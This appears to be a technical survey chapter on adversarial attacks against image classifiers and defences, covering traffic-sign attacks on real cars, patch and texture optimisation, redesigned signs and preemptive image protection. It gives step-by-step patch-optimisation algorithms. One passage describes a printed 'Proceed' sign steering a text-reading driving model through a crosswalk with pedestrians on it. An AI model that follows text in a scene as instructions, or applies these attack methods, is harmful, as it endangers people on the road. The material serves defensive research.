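In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues attacked a production car's sign-recognition system. They worked for Harman, an automotive supplier, but had no access to the system's weights or design and saw only its final output. They therefore trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs, optimised altered signs to fool those classifiers, and hoped the signs would also fool the car. They chose speed limits because most commercial systems at the time recognised no other signs.

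The researchers changed the usual method in two ways. They drew a new set of random views at every optimisation step, where earlier work had fixed the set in advance, and they penalised every colour except shades of grey so that the alterations might pass for wear or sun damage. At first they expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer. They report that the signs fooled the car consistently in real driving, which shows that such an attack is possible but not how many other cars it would work on.

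When researchers later tried published attacks on commercial systems, the overall success rates were much lower than they had expected from the academic results. One plausible reason is that the attacks transfer poorly between detectors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, re-tested an older attack called SIB in simulated scenes. It succeeded in 98.6% of scenes against the detector its designers had optimised it for, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% against seven others.

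Memory is another potential factor. Many commercial systems store a sign once they have recognised it and keep it for that stretch of road, even if they fail to recognise it in later frames. This changes what an attacker has to achieve. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would take a majority vote over several frames. Suppose that a car sees nine frames of a sign, and that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each:

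| Attack | Success if the car takes a majority vote | Success if the car remembers any sign it recognises once |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a real sign in 85% of frames | 99.4% | 23% |
| Makes a fake sign appear in 20% of frames | 2.0% | 87% |

If a car stores every sign it detects, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed in all nine frames. With an 85% success rate per frame, the probability of that is 0.85^9, or about 0.23. An attacker with a fake sign has to succeed in only one frame, and with a 20% success rate per frame, the probability is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 0.87. These calculations treat frames as independent. Successive video frames look alike, so the real probabilities will differ, but memory will still make hiding harder and faking easier. To estimate how often an attack would work on the road, an owner therefore needs to know how the system combines frames as well as the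 success rate per frame.

Ma and colleagues tested fake signs on cars from two leading brands. They used a text-to-image model to draw pictures resembling logos or street art, some of them with pandas, and optimised these until an openly available detector classified them as traffic signs. They then drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. In 97% of passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign left over from one pass could not count as a success in the next.

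This is strong evidence that fake signs can work on commercial systems, though it comes from only two cars on one sunny afternoon. It is not evidence that stickers could hide a real stop sign from the same cars, because the cars' memory helps an attacker who shows a fake sign but hinders one who tries to hide a real sign. The pictures were also somewhat conspicuous. The attack requires that people not mistake them for the real sign, and only 21% of the 121 people surveyed did, but just 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

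A car that shows a sign on its dashboard also does not necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their picture made the car stop in all ten runs. Three versions of earlier attacks never stopped it. The car recognised one of them, SIB, only at short range, too late to affect its driving. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patches on pedestrians' T-shirts. In several tests, the detector often mistook pedestrians for stop signs, but the car did not stop. The paper leaves the reasons to future work.

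### The owner as tester

A car maker has its system's weights, so unlike an outsider it can run a white-box search for damaging stickers. An outsider could use any sticker the search finds, but might not be able to find it themselves. If a thorough search finds nothing within some set of permitted changes, an outsider who keeps to the same changes will probably find nothing either. The test is conservative because it assumes the attacker knows more than they probably do. But a step with no useful gradient can mislead the maker into thinking the search was thorough, just as it misled designers on CIFAR-10.

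In a transfer test, the maker optimises the attack on a different network and then tries it on its own. This is closer to what most outsiders can do, but a good result is weak evidence of safety because the attack may simply have been poor. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, SIB had an average success rate of 17.0% over eight detectors, while their own attack had 82.7%, so a maker that had tested only against SIB would have badly underestimated the risk. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that transfer attacks do nearly as well as direct ones when the attacker knows enough about the training data. Collections of sign photographs are public, so outsiders may have that knowledge.

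In a query-based test, the tester changes an image slightly, checks the system's output, keeps the change if it helped, and repeats. This requires only the system's outputs, not gradients or a substitute network, so the test can include the cropping, voting and memory that gradients cannot easily pass through. An outsider who tried this on a real car might have to drive past the sign for every query, whereas the maker can run thousands of recorded scenes through the whole system.

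Many researchers call both transfer and query-based attacks black-box. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for transfer attacks and classes query-based attacks as grey-box, because the model's answers give the attacker some information about it. A maker that claims robustness to black-box attacks should therefore specify which kind it tested.

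A white-box test of the network alone can overstate the danger if a later stage of the system corrects the error, as may have happened in *Dynamic Deception*. It can also understate the danger, because the maker searches only over the changes it has thought of, such as stickers in printable colours, and real attackers have other options. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on sign classifiers using near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A search over printed stickers would not find this attack, however many gradient steps it took. The light came from a persistence-of-vision display, in which rapidly changing lights merge into a picture, so an attacker could switch or change the pattern remotely. The paper reports high success rates on 12 models, from up to 20 metres away.

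Physical tests are also limited, because they are slow and usually small. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an attack that places stickers along the edge of a sign, but its physical test used A4 prints, which are much smaller than real signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports on a defence for sign classifiers. The researchers put two printed bars on a real speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks labelled 6 of the 16 cases correctly, and the same networks with the defence labelled 12 correctly. The improvement is promising, but all 16 cases come from one sign, and the researchers optimised the bars against other networks. They had the weights of the defended networks and could have run the harder test of optimising the bars against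 those, but they left this to future work.

Certification proves robustness without relying on a test attack being strong enough. PatchCleanser, a defence against stickers, covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that wherever the attacker puts a patch up to a given size, at least one mask hides it. The system classifies the image under every pair of masks. If it gives the correct label every time, no single patch of that size can change the final answer, even if the attacker knows the defence and has the weights.

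Traffic signs are a hard case for this method because a mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits of a speed limit. According to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser with ordinary networks could certify only 1.7–4.8% of test images from a German sign dataset. Training the networks for use with the masks raised this to 53.5–60.0%. Accuracy under actual patch attacks rose less, from 72.8–74.6% to 80.9–85.7%. The proof still applies only to patches of the assumed size on real signs, not to a picture of a panda that the car mistakes for a speed limit sign. A road authority could also redesign signs to make them easier to recognise, but a car maker has no control over their design.

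### Whether real attackers need small perturbations

Physical attacks illustrate the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that research on small perturbations matches no specific security problem. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what each must preserve. The most restricted attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect. A less restricted one may change it visibly but must keep its content. Others may supply any input that doesn't look suspicious, or any input at all. A limit of 8/255 per pixel doesn't describe the constraints on people who alter or fake road signs. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign may change it visibly as long as drivers still take it for an ordinary stop sign. Someone with a fake sign has no original image to stay close to and only needs to avoid suspicion.

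Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker could reach the same goal without causing a labelling error. If there is an easier way, they argue, the game between attacker and classifier may leave out something important about security. For example, a person who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it or take it down without computing a gradient, and better classifiers would not help against that.

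Defenders of the research can reply that a missing sign also affects human drivers, who may report it, whereas stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for weeks. Ma and colleagues say that an attacker can also put fake signs on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt without touching a real sign. An attacker therefore has some reason to prefer adversarial patterns to simple vandalism. This doesn't justify the pixel budget, though, because these attacks all use large, visible changes.

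### Whether owners need a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, approach the question from the owner's side and argue that most companies should not build a robust model. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. If an ordinary error costs 1 and a successful attack costs r, the costs per input are

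```
ordinary model:   (1 − p)(1 − A)      +  p · r
robust model:     (1 − p)(1 − A + z)  +  p · r · (1 − A + z)
```

The first line assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The second assumes that no attack on the robust model does, so it misclassifies attacked inputs at the same rate as other inputs. Both assumptions favour the robust model. If r = 1, the two costs are equal when z = A · p. With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses no more than 0.95 points, which leaves it with at least 94.05% accuracy. This calculation omits the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a far lower multiple for a typical recipe, nine times the cost per training step.

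The CIFAR-10 results from the previous section show what happens without assuming perfect robustness. The leading robust model there is 5.82 points less accurate than the best undefended classifier on clean images, and 73.71 points more accurate on attacked ones if every attack on the undefended model succeeds. With r = 1, the robust model is the better choice only if more than about 7% of all inputs are attacks, and few owners face a rate close to that.

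The result depends heavily on r, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court may recover it, but a fraudster can move it out of reach. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same CIFAR-10 model is worth using once attacks make up about 0.08% of inputs. The ratio could be much higher for an attack that causes a car crash, although ordinary errors in a car can also kill people, which lowers it.

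The model also treats p as fixed, which is a more serious weakness for road signs. Attackers choose their targets, so p may rise once someone publishes a design that works. Errors from one fake sign are also not independent, because the sign may fool every passing car that runs the same software, on the same day and at the same place. An owner who enters last year's attack rate into the formula could badly underestimate the losses from a successful design.

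Raff and colleagues' other main argument is stronger. They recommend changing the system around the model where this removes the risk at a lower cost. For example, a car could compare the signs it recognises with a map and ignore a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. An attacker who knew about the check would have to choose a believable limit, which would do less harm. Cars already have some protection of this kind. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) notes that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake.

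The same article describes an attack that gets past such protection. Some newer driving models use text in the scene to decide what to do. In a simulated test, a printed sign that said "Proceed" could direct such a model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The attacker needed only a message that the model treated as an instruction, not an imperceptible change. Checks around a model protect a car only if an attacker cannot defeat them through the same camera image.

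### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask of owners

Neither of the two best-known official texts specifies which attacks an owner should run. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance. It defines common terms for an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and for the stage of a model's life when the attack happens. An owner can use it to write a threat model, but it sets no budget or minimum accuracy.

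Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make the model err. What counts as appropriate depends on the circumstances and the risks, so the owner still has to decide which attackers to consider. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act leaves type-approved vehicles largely to EU vehicle law, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's sign recognition. However, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

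## Objects designed by the owner to be easier to recognise

A car maker can't change road signs, but some owners control the objects their networks must recognise. A company that lands drones on its own roofs can paint the landing pads, and a factory can print patterns on the parts its robots handle. An engineer might paint a pad bright yellow so that it stands out in fog. Salman and colleagues point out that yellow is a guess based on human eyesight, and that neural networks often rely on different features than people do. They instead use the network's gradients to compute the pattern, and call the results unadversarial examples.

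### Computing a patch or a texture

The designer controls only part of the scene, while the background, the camera angle and the weather vary. The owner's minimisation therefore becomes an average over random views, as in EoT. For a flat sticker, or patch, p on objects of class c, the designer solves

```
choose p to minimise:  average over pictures x of class c, and over t from T, of  L(θ, paste(x, t(p)), c)
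```

Here t rotates, scales and shifts the patch at random, and "paste" replaces the pixels underneath it. The weights θ stay fixed, so the method works with an already trained network. The designer is limited in the area the patch can cover, but has no limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fill the patch with random colours.
2. Take a batch of labelled training pictures and keep those of class c.
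3. Paste the patch onto each picture at a random angle, size and position.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels.
5. Move each of those pixels a small step against the sign of its gradient, then return to step 2.

The researchers optimised the patches for 30 passes through the training data, although the patches converged within the first ten. A patch could land on the background or cover part of the object, because most datasets don't mark where the object is.

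For a three-dimensional object, the designer optimises its texture, a flat image that a renderer wraps around the shape. At each step the program picks a random background and a random position for the object, renders the scene and gives the picture to the classifier. The renderer that Salman and colleagues used produces realistic pictures but no gradients. To get around this, the program renders the object a second time with a texture whose "colours" are coordinates, so that each pixel shows which point of the texture appears there. With this map, it can build a rough copy of the picture by looking up the texture's colour for each pixel. It then combines the two:

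```
picture = lookup − constant(lookup) + render
```

Back-propagation treats anything inside "constant" as a fixed number. The first two terms cancel, so the classifier receives the realistic picture, but the gradient comes only from the lookup. BPDA works the same way.

The lookup ignores lighting. Suppose a point on the texture has brightness 0.6 but lies in shadow and appears at 0.3. Under the approximation, brightening the texture by 0.1 brightens the picture by 0.1, but the true change is 0.05. For one pixel this error is harmless, because the designer uses only the sign of the gradient. It matters when the same point appears in several views that require opposite changes, because the approximation then weights those views incorrectly.

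A designer who wants several networks to recognise an object could copy two recent improvements in how attackers optimise textures. *Tex3D* (2026) describes textures that disrupt robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attack uses a renderer that supplies gradients directly. It also optimises one colour for each corner point of the 3D shape and blends the colours in between, because patterns with freely chosen pixels tended to overfit to one network and transfer badly.

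### Results on photographs, in simulation and on real objects

Salman and colleagues tested patches on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A patch covering 5% of the picture, about 50 pixels square on the usual 224 × 224 image, raised accuracy on clean pictures by a reported 26.3%. Across 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, the average gain was 31.7 percentage points.

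The first figure could mean a relative gain of 26.3% or a gain of 26.3 percentage points. The researchers name ResNet-50 as the classifier, which labels about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and so cannot gain 26.3 points. A relative gain of 26.3% would take it to about 96%. But the researchers name the smaller ResNet-18 in the appendix's detailed results, and a gain of 26.3 points would take that network from about 70% to about 96%. On either reading, the classifier still gets about 4% of the pictures wrong.

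To make the corrupted pictures, the researchers pasted on the patch and then corrupted the whole picture, including the patch. They had not used any of these corruptions when optimising the patch, so the gain does not come from fitting the patch to them.

These gains depend on choosing the patch by the true label. A picture of a tiger gets the tiger patch, so the patch acts as a label that the network can recognise, much like a QR code. The researchers tested actual QR codes by pasting one for the correct class onto each picture, corrupting the picture and running ordinary QR software on it. This worked much less well than the optimised patches. The researchers also trained a classifier to use fixed patterns of random noise, one per class, but it did worse under every corruption than the original network did with optimised patches. The optimised patches also work with a network that has not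 been adapted to them, whereas QR codes and similar markers need software designed to detect them.

The researchers tested textures on a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck in a flight and driving simulator. They placed each object at five locations in a simulated city and photographed it from 1,000 camera positions at each. The classifier was more accurate on the redesigned objects than on the standard ones, in both clear conditions and simulated bad weather. The textures were optimised for ResNet-50 but tested with ResNet-18, so they also helped a network they had not been optimised for. Because objects are hard to see in this simulator, the researchers also tried a plain white jet, but the classifier recognised it less often than the standard one.

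In the drone test, a network estimates the position of a landing pad from an overhead image, and a controller steers towards that position. With a redesigned pad, the simulated drone landed correctly more often and faster. The method also works for this task because it needs only a loss with a gradient, not a list of labels.

The physical test was small. The researchers printed patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object from 18 positions, with and without the patch. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

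| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 4 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Across all four objects, the total rises from 27 to 48 of 72 photographs. A photo caption in the paper gives 27% for the car without its patch, which is closer to five positions than four, but the car's gain is large with either count. For the coffee pot and the warplane, the difference is only three photographs each.

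### Weather is not an adversary

The threat model in these tests covers fog, odd angles, poor cameras and imperfect printing. These conditions don't depend on the pattern on the object, whereas an attacker can look for the change that undermines it most.

In the three-coordinate classifier from the first section, the owner's perturbation raised the score from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose that bad weather moves each coordinate up or down by 0.25 at random. Of the eight possible combinations, three cause an error on the original input but only one does on the owner's version, so accuracy in bad weather rises from 62.5% to 87.5%. An attacker with the same budget of 0.25 can always choose a combination that causes an error, so accuracy under attack is zero with or without the owner's design. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can no longer cause an error. Like the weather figures here, the results of Salman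 and colleagues do not show how much an attacker would have to change the input to cause an error.

### The same patch on the wrong object

Attackers also use stickers, called targeted adversarial patches, to make a classifier return a chosen label for whatever object carries them. To compute a patch for class c, the attacker minimises the same loss as the designer, with the same random placement, but averages over pictures of every class. This removes the words "and keep those of class c" from step 2 of the algorithm above. The designer's patch for "landing pad" might therefore also make the classifier label other objects as landing pads.

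The effect of a patch depends on its strength. As a simplified example, suppose the patch adds 5 to the network's score for "landing pad". In a foggy picture of a real pad, where that label scores 2 below the top label, the patch corrects an error. In a picture of a bare roof, where "landing pad" scores 4 below the top label, the same patch causes an error. If the label scores 9 below, the patch doesn't change the network's answer. A patch strong enough to correct the answer for very bad pictures of the right object will probably also make the network mislabel some good pictures of the wrong one.

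Salman and colleagues tested their patches only on objects of the matching class. Other work suggests that patches designed to help recognition do overlap with attack patches. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) design a protective border for each class of sign, and they first optimise the border with no sign inside it. The border alone has to produce the label, which is what an attacker would want. Attack patches can also resemble patches designed to help recognition. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed attack patches, includes some that look like their target, such as one with apple-like patterns. It also cites earlier patches that influenced a classifier more strongly than a real object of the target class did.

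A pattern on a roof or a road is public. Someone who photographs a landing pad and prints a copy may be able to draw a drone to another roof without querying the model or knowing its weights or gradients. *APRICOT* found that adversarial patches lose strength when people print and photograph them, and that fooling a detector is especially hard without access to it. A copied design avoids much of that difficulty because the owner has already optimised it for the right network and for a range of views. The owner also cannot hide the pattern, and would have to repaint every pad to replace it.

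Anyone can copy a QR code or a stop sign too. People recognise a fake stop sign and may remove it, but they do not know what a mottled square on a wall is for. The owner can reduce the risk with a check outside the network, such as letting the drone land only near the coordinates of a known pad.

In a variant of this setting, the designer controls an object's appearance, but someone else owns the detector that has to find it. In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*, Si, Li and colleagues (2023) compute patches for such objects by running FGSM in reverse, and report that the patches make detection much more likely. The designer may have no say in how the detector's owner handles copies.

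### Designs tested against attackers

Wang and colleagues designed protective borders that surround a sign without covering it. They tested the borders against adversarial patches, projected light and 16 kinds of corruption, and the borders generally did better than the patches of Salman and colleagues. However, they define the task as adding a border to a picture that already contains the attack. This leaves out an attacker who sees the border first and optimises against it, which is the more likely order for a real sign.

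They also found that a design can work less well when several networks must share it. When they optimised a patch of the older type for one network on CIFAR-10, that network labelled 98.16% of corrupted pictures correctly. When they optimised the patch for several networks together, the same network labelled 70.36% correctly.

Yang (2024), in *RED*, replaces the background of each road sign with a grid of coloured squares. The classifier labels many small windows of the picture separately and takes a majority vote. A sticker can affect only the windows it touches, so the sign is safe if the remaining windows contain enough information. The windows on current signs often contain too little. With windows that show 20% of the picture, a classifier for American signs was right 65% of the time on current signs and 99% of the time on signs with a 3 × 3 grid. Yang optimises the colours and the classifier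 together, without simulating any attack.

With patches covering 30% of the picture, voting alone gave 63% accuracy on the American signs, and voting with redesigned signs gave 95%. Yang also printed eight redesigned signs, took about 50 outdoor photographs of each, and reports 93–99% accuracy on these under various patch and sticker attacks. The main text doesn't say whether the patches were stuck on the printed signs or added digitally to the photographs.

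Some of the comparison figures suggest that the attacks were weak. On German signs without the new design, the voting classifier scored 84% on clean pictures but 91% when a patch covered 10% of each picture. The classifier made more errors without an attack than with one, so either the attack search performed badly or the two figures come from different sets of pictures. Yang did include an attack with several small patches aimed at the voting step, and the redesigned signs held up well against it, but the size of their advantage over current signs remains uncertain.

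### Traffic signs optimised against the worst case

Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, put the attacker into the design problem itself. They treat the official standard for traffic signs as something to optimise along with the classifier's weights:

```
choose S and θ to minimise:  average over signs s in S, and pictures x of s, of  [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
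```

S is the standard that specifies how each class of sign looks. With S fixed, this is ordinary adversarial training. The designer moves first, and the attacker then perturbs pictures of the redesigned signs with full knowledge of the network. The attacker's budget is measured from the new design, which is also what drivers would see.

The researchers kept the signs' outer shapes and red borders, which carry meaning for drivers, and changed the pictograms inside. For each of seven signs, including "no trucks" and "slippery road", they collected five alternative drawings from the internet. There were 78,125 possible combinations, too many to test, so they used a greedy search that chose the drawing for one sign at a time. They adversarially trained five networks for each candidate drawing and kept the drawing with the highest average robust accuracy.

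They then used gradients to choose a single colour for each pictogram. In each round, the program trains the network briefly on pictures with the current colours, attacks the pictures of one class, and computes how the loss on the attacked pictures changes with the pictogram's colour. It then shifts the colour slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next class. The network has to be trained as the colours change, because otherwise it stays most robust on the colours it started with.

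Each colour change requires a new set of pictures, and it would be impractical to manufacture and photograph new signs 600 times. The researchers therefore pasted the pictograms into 14 photographed scenes from Austrian highways and varied the results with blur, noise and other effects that have usable gradients, which gave 22,050 pictures.

| Network and attacker | Clean, current signs | Clean, new signs | Robust, current signs | Robust, new signs |
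|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8/255 per pixel | 87.84 | 93.47 | 49.25 | 74.43 |
| MobileNet, 8/255 per pixel | 77.29 | 89.33 | 28.09 | 60.58 |
| ResNet-18, stickers on 5% of pixels | 95.81 | 97.11 | 67.53 | 83.86 |
| MobileNet, stickers on 5% of pixels | 92.50 | 95.58 | 45.28 | 69.86 |

All figures are percentages. Both columns for current signs come from adversarially trained networks, so the ResNet-18 gains of 25.18 and 16.33 points are on top of a standard defence. Clean accuracy also rises. Most of the benefit came from the colours. The new pictograms did worse in random colours, or in seven colours chosen to be as different as possible, than in their usual colours, so the optimisation did more than make the signs easy to tell apart.

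The evaluation was more demanding than Yang's. The researchers used AutoAttack for the pixel budget. For stickers, a published attack performed poorly with its fixed positions, so they built a stronger one that searches for the four most damaging positions and can use any colour. They also ran a verification program on pictures that had survived AutoAttack. It found no successful attack but couldn't prove any picture safe within ten minutes, so the robust accuracies remain upper bounds.

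All the attacks were digital. Shua and colleagues argue that real stickers would do less damage than their figures suggest, because of printing errors and camera noise. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark that places patches realistically on more than 14,000 photographed signs, gives this some support. It found that patch attacks may be less dangerous than earlier work suggested, but also that success in simpler simulations doesn't predict success in practice, so the gain from redesign could be quite different on a real road. Attackers may also exceed the 5% limit. Ma and colleagues altered the whole appearance of signs and report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests.

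### Who could change a sign

Drivers have to read the new signs as well. Shua and colleagues showed volunteers a legend explaining each sign, then pictures of the signs, and analysed the answers of 108 people. Average accuracy was 94% for current signs, 93% for signs optimised against stickers and 90% for signs optimised against pixel changes. Only the drop from 94% to 90% was statistically significant. It means that errors rose from 6% to 10%, and every driver would face that increase in exchange for protection against rare attacks. The volunteers also had the legend and were not driving, so the test may understate the errors people would make on the road. The researchers leave colour-blind people to future work, which is a serious gap for a method that relies mainly on colour.

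Governments set the standards for road signs, in many countries under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, so a new colour scheme would need their agreement. The authority that chose the design would not own the networks that read the signs. But when the researchers discarded their network and trained new ones on the finished designs, robust accuracy against pixel changes stayed within about 3 points, so each car maker could probably train its own network. Old signs would still stay on the roads for years, with no better protection than they have now.

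Shua and colleagues say their method is not ready for deployment, partly because they tested only seven of at least 43 signs. They also optimised a separate set of signs for each attacker, but an authority can install only one set. They suggest licence plates as a more practical use because economic and policy constraints may be weaker there.

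## Images perturbed by the defender before an attacker intercepts them

The designer of a road sign or landing pad modifies the object before a camera records it. A defender can also perturb the finished picture, provided they get to it before the attacker does. In *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, Moon, An and Song describe a user who uploads a photograph to a social media service, where a classifier tags it automatically. A man in the middle, an attacker who intercepts data in transit, alters the file so that the classifier gives it a wrong tag, perhaps one that insults the user. The user has the photograph first, so software on their phone or computer can perturb it before sending it. Unlike the objects that Salman and colleagues designed for bad weather, the protected picture has to withstand an attacker.

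### Searching for a picture that resists attack

The defender needs more than a low loss on the picture itself, because the loss may still be high on another picture that the attacker can reach. Moon and colleagues therefore define a robust region for each attacker's budget ε. A picture belongs to the region if the classifier gives it the same label as every other picture within ε of it. Starting from the original x_o, the defender looks for a picture x_r in this region, and may move by at most δ:

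```
choose x_r to minimise:  max over x_a of L(θ, x_a, ŷ)

with |x_r − x_o| ≤ δ  and  |x_a − x_r| ≤ ε  in every pixel
```

Here x_a is the attacker's picture, and ŷ is the label that the classifier gives to the original. The problem has the same two levels as adversarial training, except that the defender adjusts the picture and leaves the weights alone. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the original, or from a random picture within δ of it.
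2. Run 20 steps of PGD from a random point within ε of the current picture, to find a damaging x_a.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x_a.
4. Move the current picture a small step against that gradient, and project it back to within δ of the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times.

The defender wants x_r to keep the label ŷ and wants no attack to be able to change that label. A worst-case loss below log 2 (about 0.69) ensures both, because the classifier then gives ŷ a probability above one half on every image within the attacker's reach, including x_r. On CIFAR-10, 99.3% of the correctly classified test images met this condition, with PGD used to approximate the worst case.

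The inner search is unnecessary in the three-coordinate classifier from the first section, because an attacker with a budget of 0.15 can lower the score by 0.6 from any starting point. The defender therefore only has to raise the score. Moving each coordinate by 0.1, from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, and the attacker can then lower it only to 0.2. In a deep network, the amount an attacker can lower the score varies from image to image, so the defender has to search for an image where that amount is small.

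### Why the original has to stay secret

Moon and colleagues define protection separately for two attackers. Their grey-box attacker knows the classifier completely but doesn't know that anyone has altered the image. This attacker takes the altered image, x_r, for the original and looks for a misclassified image within ε of it. An image is preemptively robust against this attacker if some x_r within the defender's budget has the correct label and lies in the robust region.

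The white-box attacker also knows how the defence works. This attacker tries to estimate the original image and must stay within ε of it, not of x_r. An image counts as preemptively robust against a given white-box attack if the model still labels the attack's output correctly, or if that output lies more than ε from the original.

In the example, an attacker who locates the original can still reach (0.35, 0.35, 0.15), with a score of −0.2, so the defender deletes the original after perturbing it. But an attacker who knows the weights and the defender's budget can reconstruct it. Because the score rises with a and c and falls with b, the attacker can infer that the defender added 0.1 to a and c and subtracted 0.1 from b. Reversing those changes gives the original, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

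The reconstruction has to be quite accurate. Suppose the attacker believes the defender's budget was 0.12. They reconstruct the original as (0.48, 0.22, 0.28), use their full 0.15 and arrive at (0.33, 0.37, 0.13). The score there is −0.28, so the classifier is wrong, but every coordinate is 0.17 from the true original, more than the 0.15 allowed, so the attack fails under the definition. If the attacker uses only three quarters of the budget, they reach (0.3675, 0.3325, 0.1675), where the score is −0.13 and every coordinate is within the limit. Moon and colleagues tried their white-box attack with a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the budget, and reported the lowest accuracy.

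The attacker tries to reconstruct the original from the intercepted image x_r by running the defender's algorithm with the sign of the update reversed. This works well if the defender started from the original. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit, when the defender started from a random point instead, about 80% of the reconstructions ended up near the edge of the permitted region around the original. A new random start for each image is the kind of replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to have.

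The following accuracies, in per cent, are for adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. Defender and attacker have equal budgets.

| Dataset and budget | Clean, with protection | Attacked, no protection | Protected, grey-box attacker | Protected, white-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 86.72 | 51.68 | 81.70 | 86.72 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 0.5 | 90.85 | 71.21 | 83.56 | 79.48 |
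| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 56.24 | 27.52 | 47.14 | 56.24 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 distance 3.0 | 55.05 | 27.58 | 43.32 | 37.49 |

With per-pixel budgets, the white-box attacker never succeeds, although the grey-box attacker, who knows less, does. The white-box attacker is not allowed to use the grey-box attack, because that attack can end up as far as 2ε from the original. A reconstruction that is slightly too far off in one pixel also disqualifies a white-box attack. The white-box test is therefore not a harder version of the grey-box test, and for per-pixel budgets the grey-box figures are the safer estimate. They still show a gain of 30 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 20 on ImageNet.

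A real attacker may have little reason to keep the image within a set distance of the original, because the service and its visitors see only the image that arrives. The user saw the original but has deleted it, and probably wouldn't notice whether a pixel's value had changed by 8/255 or 16/255.

### When the defender starts from a wrong label

The defender in this scheme is the user, who usually has a photograph without a label. Moon and colleagues therefore use the classifier's own prediction, ŷ, in place of the label. Unlike a test-time defender, the user can get this prediction before any attack, but the classifier can still be wrong.

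Suppose the input is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and the correct label requires a positive score. The score is −0.1, so the classifier is wrong even without an attack. The defender trusts the prediction and moves the input to (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), which lowers the score to −0.5 and makes the error harder to correct. Correcting it now takes a change of more than 0.125 per coordinate, whereas just over 0.025 would have been enough before.

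The method tries to make the network's original label for each image robust, even when that label is wrong, so protection leaves a given network's clean accuracy practically unchanged. In the per-pixel tests, about 13% of the CIFAR-10 images and 44% of the ImageNet images have wrong labels before protection. A user could avoid reinforcing these errors by typing in the right labels, though this would be somewhat inconvenient.

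The model owner can help by training the network for use with protected pictures. In Moon and colleagues' version, each training step first changes a picture to lower its loss, then attacks the result, and then fits the weights to the attacked picture. The original pictures may lie close to ones the network misclassifies, as long as their protected versions don't. For the per-pixel budgets, this raises clean accuracy to 88.54% on CIFAR-10 and 61.01% on ImageNet, and grey-box accuracy to 82.88% and 48.24%. But a user cannot retrain somebody else's classifier, and even the basic method requires the classifier's weights to compute gradients.

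### Certified bounds and a network that perturbs

The defender's search with PGD may miss the worst attack. Moon and colleagues partly addressed this by combining their method with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. Its owner can use the size of the majority to certify, with high statistical confidence, that the answer won't change within a calculated ℓ2 distance of the picture. When the defender perturbed the pictures beforehand, the share of CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled and certified at distance 0.5 rose from 55.58% to 77.95%. On ImageNet, the share at distance 3.0 rose from 12.68% to 27.89%.

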